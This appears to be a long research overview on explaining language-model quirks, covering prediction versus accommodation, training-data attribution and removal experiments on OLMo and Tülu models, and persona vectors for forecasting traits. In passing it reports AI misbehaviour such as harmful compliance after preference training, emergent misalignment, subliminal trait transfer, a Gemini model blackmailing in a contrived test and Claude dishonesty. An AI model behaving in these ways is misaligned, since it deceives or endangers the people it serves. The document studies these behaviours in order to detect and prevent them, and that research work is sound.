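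A supporter of the vague account might claim after the event that Claude's warmth was bound to turn spiritual. This version gives bliss a probability of 100%. But supporters could have made 50 such versions, one for each quirk, and before the event there was no reason to prefer this one. Each version therefore had only a fiftieth of the account's initial credibility, and a fiftieth of 100% is 2%, the same probability that the vague account gave bliss. Colin Howson made a similar point about theories in general, in an argument summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argued that filling in a theory's blank adds a claim, so the filled-in theory can't be more probable than the one with the blank left open.

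The definite account's advantage is legitimate only if the 40% did not come from the transcripts. Hardly anyone writes down such numbers for quirks. People who explain a quirk afterwards tend to remember that their account fitted well and forget how many other outcomes it would have fitted.

### Does it matter which came first?

Philosophers use the term "accommodation" for choosing or adjusting a theory to fit evidence that is already known. They have argued since the nineteenth century about whether such evidence supports a theory less than evidence the theory predicted.

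Popper (1957) complained about theories whose followers saw confirmation everywhere. He wrote that a Marxist could not open a newspaper without finding evidence for his view of history, both in the news and in its presentation. Popper's answer was falsifiability, the requirement that a scientific theory rule out some possible observations. His favourite example was Einstein's theory of gravity, which predicted how much starlight would bend when passing the sun. Astronomers could have measured a different amount during the 1919 eclipse.

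By this standard, an account that fits blissful and sober conversations equally well is not yet a testable explanation of either. But falsifiability alone doesn't determine how much support a theory gets from the facts its author built it to explain. Popper did not think evidence could make a theory probable at all.

John Worrall, quoted in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence* (Mayo, 1996), argued that evidence can test a theory if scientists did not use it to construct the theory, even if they already knew about it. This condition is known as use-novelty. Astronomers had long known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit, for example, but Einstein did not use it to build his theory, so it could still count as a test. If a theorist does build a theory around a fact, the fit may reveal only the theory's "adaptability and the ingenuity of its proponents".

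Worrall later allowed that facts of this kind can give an explanation limited support. For example, physicists can calculate the wavelength of a sodium lamp's light from the light and dark bands it produces. The bands then support the claim that sodium light is a wave of that length, but only if there are separate grounds for thinking that light is a wave. The feedback loop explanation similarly leaves open which tendency the two copies amplify, and the transcripts were the reason for choosing warmth. On Worrall's view, the transcripts support the completed explanation only if there is other evidence for the loop.

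*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) offers a little support of that kind. It reports that when models talked to copies of themselves, conversations with the same opening separated over time, with each model settling into its own region. This is what we would expect if the copies amplified whatever tendencies a model already had, and Bowman hadn't used the result to arrive at his explanation. But the result would also fit any other account on which models have different habits.

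Mayo argues that Worrall's rule excludes good evidence along with bad. Within 24 hours of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, nineteen callers had claimed responsibility. Few people took them seriously, because the attack was already on the news and anyone could have phoned in a claim, guilty or not. The investigators also worked backwards from known facts. They found a piece of truck chassis and used its identification number to trace the man who had rented the van. Although they had derived their conclusion from the evidence it fitted, it was well supported, because the number would hardly have led to that van if another vehicle had carried the bomb.

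For Mayo, a good test is a severe one, meaning that the hypothesis would probably have failed it if the hypothesis were false. For example, the average of a class's exam scores is calculated from the scores, so it is bound to fit them, but a wrong average would not have fitted. By contrast, the reward explanation of Claude's bliss resembles the phone calls, because someone could have come up with it whether or not rewards had anything to do with the bliss.

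Popper's favourite example, the 1919 eclipse test of Einstein's theory, also involved a decision made after the results were in. Astronomers discarded one set of measurements that seemed to contradict Einstein, after concluding that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo thinks they were right, because the evidence for the damage was good. Hudson, a critic cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia, thinks there were reasons to doubt that conclusion, and that a hypothesis built to fit the data deserves suspicion from the start.

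Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, propose that accommodation is defective only when nothing guards against overfitting. Overfitting means matching a theory so closely to one set of data that it captures accidents as well as the underlying pattern, and then predicts new data badly. Their analysis draws on a formula by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a type of theory will predict:

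score = log(probability of the data under its best-fitting version) − number of adjustable parameters

With natural logarithms, an extra adjustable parameter improves the score only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable. We can't apply this rule literally to explanations of the bliss, because nobody has counted their adjustable parts, but it shows why fit alone is a poor guide. Pitt and Myung, in *When a good fit can be bad*, similarly warn that models of human thought can fit data well for reasons unrelated to how people think.

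Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists. Annie has all the data before she proposes a theory, while Penny proposes hers after seeing only part of the data and correctly predicts the rest. Penny's success gives no extra reason to believe her theory if Annie arrives at the same one, or if outsiders can calculate and compare the two theories' scores. But if outsiders can't see the theories or how the scientists built them, Penny's success suggests that she did not overfit. Explanations of quirks in commercial assistants are usually much closer to this last case, since the public knows little about the training and can't tell how many explanations the developer tried.

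Proposing a hypothesis before seeing the data does not in itself make it better supported. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary" in 1921. He argued that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some other reason to believe it, and that reason provides the extra support. A lucky guess has no such reason behind it, so it gets no extra support from being made early.

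Patrick Maher's thought experiment seems to point the other way. One person correctly predicts 99 coin tosses, while another watches the tosses and recites the results. Both then say that the next toss will be heads. Most people would trust the first person much more. But Marc Lange pointed out that if the tosses had strictly alternated between heads and tails, people would trust the two about equally. Predicting an apparently random sequence is impressive because it suggests that the person has a method. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall concludes that Maher had not shown that the order of theory and evidence matters in any scientifically significant way.

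A dated forecast still shows others that the forecaster did not use the outcome, but it can also bias the people who check it. In an epigraph to Mayo's chapter, the physicist Steven Weinberg notes that when a theorist makes a true prediction, the experimenter knows what result to expect. Researchers who expect bliss could count ambiguous transcripts as examples of it, so they would need to define bliss in advance.

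A post hoc explanation can become well supported if it passes a test it could have failed. One explanation of the bliss has already been tested this way. Jake Eaton, the other interviewer, said he really only saw the behaviour in Claude, which would suggest a cause peculiar to Anthropic, such as how it trains Claude's character. If so, other companies' models should not behave the same way. Lopez-Sola and colleagues ran 60-message conversations between copies of seven models and had one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge which conversations reached the spiritual phases. Sonnet 4.5 itself reached them within the first half, but so did Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B. Anthropic's own Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

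The researchers ran only a handful of conversations per model, with a prompt that encouraged exploration, but the result counts against a cause found only at Anthropic. Someone who still favors such a cause could argue that the other companies trained their models on text that included Claude's published conversations. That may be true, but they would then have to show that models trained without such text don't drift towards bliss.

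## Does removing the suspected training data remove the quirk?

If part of the training data causes a quirk, a model trained without that part should show the quirk less. Researchers can check this by deleting the suspected examples, retraining from the same starting point and measuring the behaviour in the new model. This is the strongest test of an after-the-fact explanation that attributes a quirk to data, because the result can contradict the explanation and the two models differ in little except the deleted examples. OpenAI's filter for creature words was not such a test, because the company also removed the suspected reward.

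To test this, researchers train one copy of the model without the suspected examples and another without an equal number of randomly chosen ones. They need the second copy because deleting any data leaves the model with less training, which may weaken a habit whatever caused it, and because two training runs rarely produce quite the same model. If some examples matter more than others, deleting those should reduce the behaviour more than random deletion does (*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, 2026), but this doesn't always happen. For *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), researchers deleted 244 of 1,000 examples that a forecast had marked as harmful. This worked better than random deletion in two models, but random deletion worked better in GPT-4.1, and a second selection of examples gave the same result.

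### Ranking the suspects

Post-training datasets can contain hundreds of thousands of examples, so researchers can't retrain the model once for each example, leaving that example out. Even if they could, random variation between runs would make the results noisy, as *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) points out. Researchers instead use training data attribution, a family of methods that estimate which examples are responsible for a behaviour. They use these methods to rank all the examples, then delete the highest-ranked ones.

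Some methods use gradients. A gradient records how a quantity would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. An influence function uses gradients to estimate what would happen to a behaviour if one training example counted for slightly more. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, give the score of an example *z* as:

influence of *z* = −(gradient of the behaviour) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the error on *z*)

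Here the "behaviour" is the average log probability that the model gives to a set of answers showing it, and the "error" is large when the model gives the training answer in *z* a low probability. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters to reduce the error. H is a matrix that describes the curvature of the total training error, and its inverse accounts for the parameters moving further in some directions than in others. A positive score means that giving *z* more weight should make the behaviour more likely. H is far too large to compute exactly for a language model, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC.

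Other methods compare activations. Researchers take the model's average activations on answers that show the behaviour and subtract its average activations on answers that don't, which gives a direction for the behaviour. They then rank training examples by how closely their activations align with that direction. The simplest method is to have a language model read every example and judge how strongly each one would encourage the behaviour.

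These methods can identify different training examples, so a ranking is only a hypothesis until someone retrains the model to test it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) looked for the Tülu 3 examples that make a model less safe, and its gradient ranking and judge differed most clearly on the maths data. In one maths dataset, the gradient ranking more often removed word problems and kept problems with explicit algebra, a distinction with no obvious connection to safety. The paper calls these patterns "suggestive rather than established".

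### A success with OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, ran the test on an unplanted quirk in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused almost all harmful requests. After direct preference optimisation, it still refused them when they came alone, but sometimes complied when the user added a harmless formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

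The preference data consisted of 378,341 pairs of answers. For each prompt, the developers collected answers from a pool of 20 language models and asked GPT-4o to grade them. They used the highest-graded answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest.

To build a direction for the quirk, Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 harmful prompts and kept 150 on which only the preference-trained model misbehaved, and only when the prompt included a formatting instruction. They ran a harmful and a harmless answer to each prompt through the earlier, fine-tuned model and averaged the differences in activations. Adding this direction to the earlier model's activations raised its compliance from 0% to 29% on prompts with a formatting instruction but had minimal effect on the same kind of request without one, so the direction seemed to capture this quirk rather than harmfulness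 in general.

They then calculated a direction for each training pair, from the rejected answer to the preferred one, and ranked the pairs by similarity to the quirk. In the top pairs, the preferred answer typically complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a summary from Goodfire, where Aranguri works, describes a pair in which the user asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance and the preferred answer supplied it.

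Finally, Xiao and Aranguri repeated the preference training without the top-ranked pairs. They also tried keeping these pairs but switching the labels, so that training favoured the refusal. They tested each new model on 120 prompts from real users, with 100 answers to each. For the model trained on the unchanged data, 7.63% of the answers were harmful.

| How they chose the pairs | Harmful answers, 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 switched | Cost of ranking |
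|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 4.96% | none |
| Gradients | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 2.51% | $320 |
| Activations | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 1.66% | $30 |
| Language-model judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 3.73% | $500 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs that ranked highest by activations, about 8% of the data, cut the harmful rate by 63%, to 2.86%. Random removals left the rate between 6.67% and 8.18%, so differences of about a percentage point between runs probably mean little. The drop to 2.86% is much larger, which is good evidence that these pairs were a major cause. They may not have been the only one, because the model trained without them still complied in nearly 3% of answers, and the model before preference training hardly ever did.

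The gradient method did worse with 30,000 pairs removed than with 12,000. Xiao and Aranguri suspect that gradients become noisy for examples that are less similar to the target, though one unlucky training run could also produce this pattern.

Switching the labels of the same 30,000 pairs cut the harmful rate by 78%, but this figure is harder to interpret because switching random pairs produced nearly half of that fall, bringing the rate down to 4.96%. A switched pair trains the model away from an answer that the rest of the data would favour, so switching many pairs may weaken the whole stage of training. The model's score on a maths test also fell from 72.5% to about 68%, and it fell by about as much when the pairs were random. Removing the pairs instead left maths and instruction-following scores about the same, and the model refused only slightly more harmless requests.

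The researchers also checked which of the 20 language models had written the suspicious answers. Leaving out all pairs from the four most over-represented models cut the harmful rate by up to 85%, more than any removal of individual pairs. This suggests that the choice of models to supply the answers was a cause of the quirk.

Ranking by activations cost a tenth as much as ranking by gradients, although the $30 excludes the cost of building the direction. Retraining is the larger obstacle. Each figure in the table required a complete run of preference training, so Xiao and Aranguri tested only one behaviour in one family of models. They could run the experiment only because the Allen Institute (Ai2) publishes the individual preferred and rejected answers.

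### From an unknown failure to its data

Xiao and Aranguri needed examples of the quirk before they could rank anything. Murray and colleagues use SURF to find failures and a second tool to trace them. SURF starts from a long list of prompt features, such as "The query is in Russian". In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five features. The assistant under test answers them, and a judge scores how well each answer matches a written description of the failure. Features of the high-scoring prompts get more weight in the next round. After 5 to 15 rounds, the search usually settles on one kind of prompt, so the researchers run about 15 searches in parallel to find several kinds.

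The second tool, TURF, needs access to the training data. One language model lists ten features of the bad answer without knowing what is wrong with it, and a second model picks those most responsible for the failure. TURF then retrieves the 1,000 most similar answer features in the training data and counts which prompt features came with them. For the code that Tülu 3 writes in reply to formal requests, 831 of the 1,000 came with elaborate vocabulary in the prompt. This is still a correlation, and a feature common throughout the data could also get a high count.

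Murray and colleagues therefore tested some of their explanations by changing the data. For example, Tülu 3 sometimes denies true facts. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he did not invent it. The suspected source was a dataset of about 11,000 prompts meant to teach the model to disagree with users when they are wrong. Around 250 of these prompts credit someone with an invention that wasn't theirs, such as by asking when James Watt invented the airplane, and the training answers correct the user.

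The researchers trained several models, varying the number of these corrections and the number of added examples in which the invention was real and the model simply answered. Models that saw fewer corrections or more real inventions denied fewer true claims, and all the models still rejected over 90% of false ones. The behaviour changed with the amount of each kind of data, which is stronger evidence than a single removal could provide. Leaving out the rest of the 11,000 prompts also made the models less likely to contradict users, so the 250 corrections were only part of the cause.

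Another quirk traced to training data is that Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct". More than 100,000 training examples contain this pattern, and 93% of the two-part problems in the data come with the phrase. When the researchers trained on the same problems with the phrase deleted, the model never used it, which rules out pretraining as the source. Both experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning.

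### A failure with OLMo 3

Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, expected results like these from OLMo 3 and mostly did not get them. To keep costs down they made a small version of its supervised fine-tuning. They took the 7-billion-parameter model as it stood after mid-training, added a small set of trainable parameters, and trained those on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the full dataset. They then chose seven behaviours that were more common after this training than before:

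- using bold type and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards politically liberal answers
- leaning towards the positions of the Chinese Communist Party
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing possibly harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, the researchers ranked the training examples by their suspected influence, using gradients, activations, a language-model judge and a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations). They then retrained the model without the top 10%, and in a second round without the top 25%. With 10% removed, none of the methods did better than random removal on most behaviours, and removing 25% changed little. One of the behaviours was telling users that their feelings were valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples, or about 50,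 mention both validity and feelings or concerns, and removing 2,500 examples chosen for their influence on this behaviour did not make it less frequent.

References to ethical frameworks did fall in one case, but that copy had barely learned to act as an assistant. Refusal was the only behaviour that the researchers could reliably reduce by filtering the training data. Training on coding problems alone did not increase refusal, but adding the examples ranked highest for refusal to the coding data brought it back. Together, these results make the data explanation for refusal fairly convincing.

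Rosser and Lee deleted every bold marker from the training data, but the OLMo 3 model still used bold in as many of its answers as before. The same kind of edit had completely eliminated the phrase "I hope it is correct" from Tülu 3's answers. That phrase is specific to one collection of maths problems, while the OLMo 3 model had probably been trained on assistant-style text containing bold type long before fine-tuning.

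Faulty ranking methods could also have caused the failure, so Rosser and Lee tried the methods on an easier problem. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on the mixture produced emergent misalignment (broad harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow dataset) in 18.7% of answers. Removing half of the data lowered the rate to 13.9% when the half was chosen at random, 12.2% when chosen by gradients, 6.1% by activations, 2.7% by the probe and zero by the judge, which had found 97% of the financial examples.

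At least three of the methods can therefore find a cause that is large and easy to recognise. But half of this mixture was bad advice on a single subject, so the result is only weak evidence that the methods could find a few dozen subtle examples among 25,000.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) obtained similarly good results on narrow datasets. The standard gradient method estimates how much a training example affects one particular answer. Their version estimates how much the example would raise the model's activations along a persona vector, such as the one for "evil", which should make the ranking depend less on shared wording. They fine-tuned models on four datasets, which contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistaken maths. Half of each dataset was harmless. In every case, removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered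 the trait score, and the new method outperformed standard influence functions.

Some flawed examples also did more harm than others. Kowal and colleagues report in a summary of the work that training on all of the insecure-code data produced an "evil" score of roughly 1%, while training on only the most influential part produced about 10%. Methods that skip the gradients ran up to 20 times faster, but became unreliable when the data looked nothing like the behaviour. On the maths mistakes, the simplest of these methods sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples.

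### Taught or brought out

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the OLMo 3 result. Fine-tuning may teach these behaviours through faint traces spread over nearly all the data, so that no small part is responsible. Or the model may have learned them earlier, as parts of an assistant character, and fine-tuning merely brings that character out. If the second explanation is right, almost any assistant-like data would produce all of the behaviours together, much as in the character account of where quirks come from.

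Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the behaviours, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. This suggests that the behaviours come together as parts of one character, but the researchers acknowledge that the coding answers could themselves contain faint traces of every behaviour.

Other results support the second explanation. OLMo 3's mid-training included data from Tülu 3, so the model had already seen many assistant answers. When the researchers started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay," the model moved closer to the fine-tuned version on most behaviours without further training, but it did not refuse more. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have taught the model to refuse, which would explain why filtering worked on refusal.

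If mid-training had already instilled the other behaviours, filtering should work better on a model that skipped mid-training. Rosser and Lee tested this for two behaviours. Filtering was somewhat more effective, especially for the remarks about valid feelings, but less so than they would have expected. These remarks are hard to reconcile with either explanation, because several checks suggested that fine-tuning did teach them, yet no filtering method removed them in the main experiment.

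The study's small scale may also have affected the results. Only 49% of the small model's answers were usable as assistant answers, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3. A copy that is a worse assistant by chance will tend to score lower on all of these behaviours, which makes a modest effect of filtering hard to see. Full training might therefore give different results, although *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that filtering fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly for Google's Gemini as well.

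### When the cause is too diffuse

Removal can fail even when the suspected data did cause the quirk, because other examples may teach the same thing. Suppose that any 50 of 500 similar examples are enough to teach a habit. Removing them one at a time would show no effect, and a filter that catches 90% would still leave enough to teach it. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* reports that this kind of redundancy makes attribution less accurate. A small number of examples can be enough in practice, too. Murray and colleagues traced Tülu 3's habit of claiming that Ai2 had made other companies' models to 220 prompts about its identity in a dataset of 940,000.

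The older study *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) likewise found no small set of examples critical to learning a concept. A model can still learn a concept such as "zebra" after many examples are removed, because it can learn it from the rest. A general habit of assistants may persist for the same reason.

Luo and colleagues used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data for four models, targeting the tendency to decline unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. But keeping the prompts and rewriting the answers raised or lowered the tendency as intended, and by more than rewriting random examples did. On one test of refusing harmful requests, OLMo 2 7B scored 0.84 with the original data, 0.83 after the researchers deleted the examples that supposedly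 helped most, and 0.42 after they instead rewrote the answers in those examples to comply.

Rewriting the suspected answers may be a better way to fix a quirk than removing them, but it is a weaker test of whether they caused it. Training on the new answers can change the behaviour even if the original answers didn't produce it. The switched labels in OLMo 2 have the same problem, because the model was learning to refuse as well as no longer learning to comply.

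Developers often fine-tune a model on answers written by another model, its teacher, and sometimes a quirk comes from that teacher. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* traces two of Gemini's traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a highly contrived test, largely to unexpected transfer from the teacher. In extreme cases, known as subliminal learning, a trait passes to the new model through text that seems unrelated to it, so a judge looking for visible signs of the trait would find none.

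*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) found that attribution methods do not reliably filter out subliminal learning either, but that removing selected tokens worked much better than removing whole examples. A cause can therefore be spread across thousands of examples but concentrated in a small part of each one, so whether researchers can remove it depends partly on whether they remove tokens or whole examples.

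So far, removing the suspected data has supported the explanation when the behaviour was distinctive, the model had not already learned it at an earlier stage, and the responsible examples shared a recognisable feature. Compliance in OLMo 2, refusal in OLMo 3 and the denial of true inventions in Tülu 3 fit this description. Formatting and political lean in OLMo 3 do not, perhaps because the model also learns them from so much other text.

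If a quirk persists after the suspected examples are removed, those examples weren't necessary for it, but it may still have come from the training data. Anyone who attributes it to data should then name another change to test, such as a different teacher model or mid-training mix, and predict its effect on the quirk. Otherwise no removal could count against the explanation, because the cause could always be in the remaining data.

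## Can persona vectors flag trait-shifting data before fine-tuning?

Attribution methods start from a quirk that someone has already seen, whereas with persona vectors researchers can try to start from a dataset and predict a trait that the model does not yet have. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how to score a fine-tuning dataset for a trait such as sycophancy, using only the data and the model as it was before fine-tuning. If the scores are accurate enough, developers could reject a harmful dataset before training on it. Because the scores are available before fine-tuning, they count as predictions, unlike the explanations of OpenAI's goblins and Claude's bliss, which came after the quirks had appeared.

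### From a description to a direction

The researcher first names a trait and describes it in ordinary language. An automated pipeline then writes prompts that elicit opposite behaviours. For sycophancy, one prompt might tell the model to agree with the user whatever the facts, while the other tells it to stay accurate even if that disappoints the user. The model answers a set of questions under both prompts, ten times each, according to *Identifying persona vectors allows AI model builders to edit out sycophancy*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

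The persona vector is the model's average activations on the answers that show the trait minus its average activations on those that don't, as in the activation methods for data attribution. The subtraction cancels most of what the two sets of answers share, such as the topics of the questions. The researcher has to choose which layer's activations to use.

The researchers checked the vectors by steering, which means pushing the model's activations along a vector while it writes. The "evil" vector made the model talk about unethical acts, and the hallucination vector made it invent information, so the vectors influence these behaviours rather than just correlate with them.

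Suppose a model's activations consisted of two numbers instead of thousands, and averaged (5, 6) over sycophantic answers and (2, 2) over honest ones. The persona vector is the difference, (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so dividing it by 5 gives a vector of length one in the same direction, (0.6, 0.8).

### Scoring a dataset

The score for a dataset is its projection difference, which measures how much further the training answers lie along the persona vector than the answers the model would have given itself:

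projection difference = mean over training examples of [*a*(training answer) − *a*(model's own answer)] · *v*

Here *a* is the model's average activation over an answer, *v* is the persona vector scaled to length one, and the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Continuing with the invented numbers, a dataset of three examples might look like this:

| Prompt | Training answer | Model's own answer | Difference | Projected on (0.6, 0.8) |
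|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 7) | (3, 3) | (3, 4) | 5.0 |
| B | (7, 1) | (3, 4) | (4, −3) | 0.0 |
| C | (2, 5) | (3, 3) | (−1, 2) | 1.0 |

The dataset's projection difference is the mean of the last column, 2.0. The training answer to prompt B differs from the model's own answer just as much as the training answer to prompt A does, but in a direction unrelated to sycophancy, so it adds nothing to the score.

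Comparing with the model's own answers removes the effect of the prompt, since a prompt in which the user seeks praise may push the activations towards sycophancy whatever the answer is. It also accounts for training answers that flatter no more than the model already does, which shouldn't make it more flattering. The developer has to have the model answer every prompt, but doesn't have to train anything.

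An average can hide a few examples that have a large effect. In the *Story Imprinting* experiment, only 100 of the 6,000 stories taught the harmful habit, and averaging over all the stories would divide the contribution of those 100 by 60. Projecting each example separately avoids this, as long as someone checks the highest scores.

### Two correlations, one forecast

Anthropic tested the method on two open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and ran further experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. They generated various datasets that induce the three unwanted traits, fine-tuned the models on them, and used GPT-4.1-mini to rate how strongly the models' answers expressed each trait. One dataset's only flaw was wrong answers to maths problems, yet a model trained on it showed all three traits.

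After fine-tuning, the researchers measured how far each model's activations had moved along a persona vector. This shift correlated strongly with how much the model expressed the trait. The agreement between these two measurements supports the claim that the vectors measure the traits they are named after. But the shift can't be used as a forecast, because developers can only measure it after training, when they could simply test the model's behaviour.

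The projection difference can be computed before fine-tuning, so its correlation with the resulting traits is the one relevant to prediction. Anthropic reports that the projection difference predicted well which of the datasets would induce which traits.

The strength of the correlation depends on which datasets the researchers chose. In an invented example, three clean datasets have a projection difference of 0 and produce a trait score of 0, while three flawed datasets have projection differences of 4, 5 and 6 and produce scores of 60, 50 and 60. The correlation across all six is 0.97, but among the three flawed datasets it is zero. The method would separate clean data from flawed data very well but would not help identify the worst of the flawed datasets. Anthropic's researchers built datasets to induce traits, so a high correlation across them could partly reflect the easier task of separating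 clean data from flawed data.

It is also unclear how much of this success the researchers could have predicted in advance. They can convert a projection difference of 2.0 into a rate of sycophantic answers only after training models on other datasets and fitting a line to the results. Before that, they can use the score only to rank datasets or predict the direction of a shift. Still, although someone could tune the choice of layer or prompts to fit known results, the score is harder to reinterpret afterwards than a word like "warm" or "thoughtful".

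### Picking out examples from real conversations

A more convincing test used real conversations between people and language models from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large dataset that nobody had built to carry a trait. The researchers calculated the projection difference of individual examples and formed three training sets for each trait, one with high-scoring examples, one with low-scoring examples and one with randomly selected examples. They then fine-tuned models on each set.

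Models trained on the high-scoring examples expressed the trait more than those trained on random examples, and the low-scoring examples typically had the opposite effect. The researchers had to calculate the scores before they could assemble the training sets. The three models could have turned out alike, or the low-scoring examples could have produced the most sycophancy. The test therefore comes close to predicting the direction of the shift in advance, although Anthropic doesn't mention a written forecast.

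The researchers also had a language model remove the examples that openly displayed the trait, and the pattern remained. The filter missed some unexpected material. Requests for romantic or sexual roleplay activated the sycophancy vector, and examples in which a model answered a vague question without asking what the user meant promoted hallucination. A model that guesses what a user wants is making something up, but a person screening conversations for false statements would probably have let such answers through.

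Choosing examples from the two ends of a large collection makes the effect as large as possible. A developer usually has one dataset and wants to know whether to delete part of it, which is a harder problem. The low-scoring sets in Anthropic's test are more relevant to that decision, and their effect was less consistent. Rosser and Lee's attempt to filter OLMo 3's data by activations mostly failed, which is compatible with Anthropic's result if a model can learn a trait as well from faint traces in the remaining data as from concentrated examples.

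### The trait has to come first

A persona vector exists only for a trait that somebody has thought of. This limits the method more than any inaccuracy in the scores, because developers usually overlook a quirk precisely because nobody was looking for it. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, note that nothing marks such data as risky and that the space of possible side effects is too large to check. (Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, do without a named trait by adding a dataset's average activations to the model, though they still choose the questions to ask it.)

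Before GPT-5.1 came out, OpenAI had as little reason to extract a persona vector for goblins as to count how often the word appeared. Someone might well have extracted one for humour or whimsy, and the answers that the Nerdy reward favoured would probably have scored high on it. But that reward was meant to encourage playfulness, so high scores would have looked like a sign that the training was working. The dishonesty of Claude Opus 4.7 is a better candidate for this method, because dishonesty is an obvious thing to check for in any new data.

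A developer could extract vectors for hundreds of traits and check every dataset against all of them. But with that many vectors, some would raise false alarms by chance. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the real side effects.

Some vectors are also hard to obtain. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found trait directions that the standard procedure cannot extract from the models it studied, although *Persona vectors* presents the pipeline as working, in principle, for any trait someone can define. This is a particular worry for harmful traits, because the procedure averages over answers that show the trait, and a model that refuses to role-play the trait gives no such answers. The 2026 paper recovered such directions by taking a vector from a related model with different fine-tuning. It leaves open whether vectors carry over between models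 in general and whether they survive fine-tuning.

### What the score leaves out

The projection difference depends on the data and the original model, but the outcome also depends on how the developer trains. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on answers with a single trait, such as unsafe medical advice, and measured how often the trait appeared both in that domain and in others. The two rates followed a simple relationship:

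Φ⁻¹(rate in the other domain) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

The function Φ⁻¹ stretches out rates near 0% and 100%. It maps 50% to 0, 84% to about 1 and 16% to about −1. The slope β describes how strongly the trait spreads. Changing the learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) or length of training mostly moved models along the same line, but changing which layers were trained changed the slope. For the spread of unsafe answers from medical advice to do-it-yourself advice, β was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three.

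Suppose both models give unsafe answers to half of the medical questions and 16% of the do-it-yourself questions. If further training raises the medical rate to 84%, the do-it-yourself rate rises to about 36% in the first model and 26% in the second. The starting rates are invented, but the researchers measured the slopes. A dataset's projection difference would be the same in both cases, so a forecaster can't use it to predict both outcomes correctly without also considering the training method.

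Mukherjee and colleagues could predict a trait's rate in other domains for a model they had left out when fitting the line. The median R², the share of variation that the predictions account for, was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe answers. These predictions require measuring the trait's rate in the training domain after fine-tuning, so they don't show what a dataset will do before training starts. They might help a developer who can't test a trained model in every domain.

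The largest gap is between a single round of fine-tuning and everything that goes into a released assistant. Anthropic's forecasts concern supervised fine-tuning, where the training answers exist in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers as it trains, so there is no fixed set to project beforehand. A developer could project early samples weighted by their reward, but the samples change as the model does. OpenAI traced the goblin habit to reinforcement learning, so the standard calculation could not have been run before the stage where the habit apparently began.

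The size of the models is another reason for caution, since 7 or 8 billion parameters was small even in 2025. A fair test of whether the method carries over would set the threshold on some models and datasets, then forecast the results for stronger models and new data. *Alignment Forecasting* tested its own, different method this way, holding out the five most capable of its 17 models and some of its datasets.

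### Repeats and a failure in 2026

Follow-up studies have mostly repeated parts of the method, and the extraction step has held up well. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found that the vectors for four traits formed gradually during pretraining of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model and then stabilised.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found that fine-tuning on data built to carry a trait raised trait expression from between 4% and 34% in the original models to between 89% and 100%. Shifts this large make some of the forecasts easy, since even a rough measure can predict an increase. The paper adds that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal. If so, a dataset that only changes how often the model declines requests could look as though it carried the trait.

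Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) report both a success and a failure in *Knowingly Wrong*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, which has nearly four times as many parameters as the Qwen model Anthropic used, on wrong answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports rules. For each subject, they sorted the answers into five levels, from slightly wrong to nonsensical. When the wrong answers were about arithmetic, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with the mildest level to over 60% with the worst.

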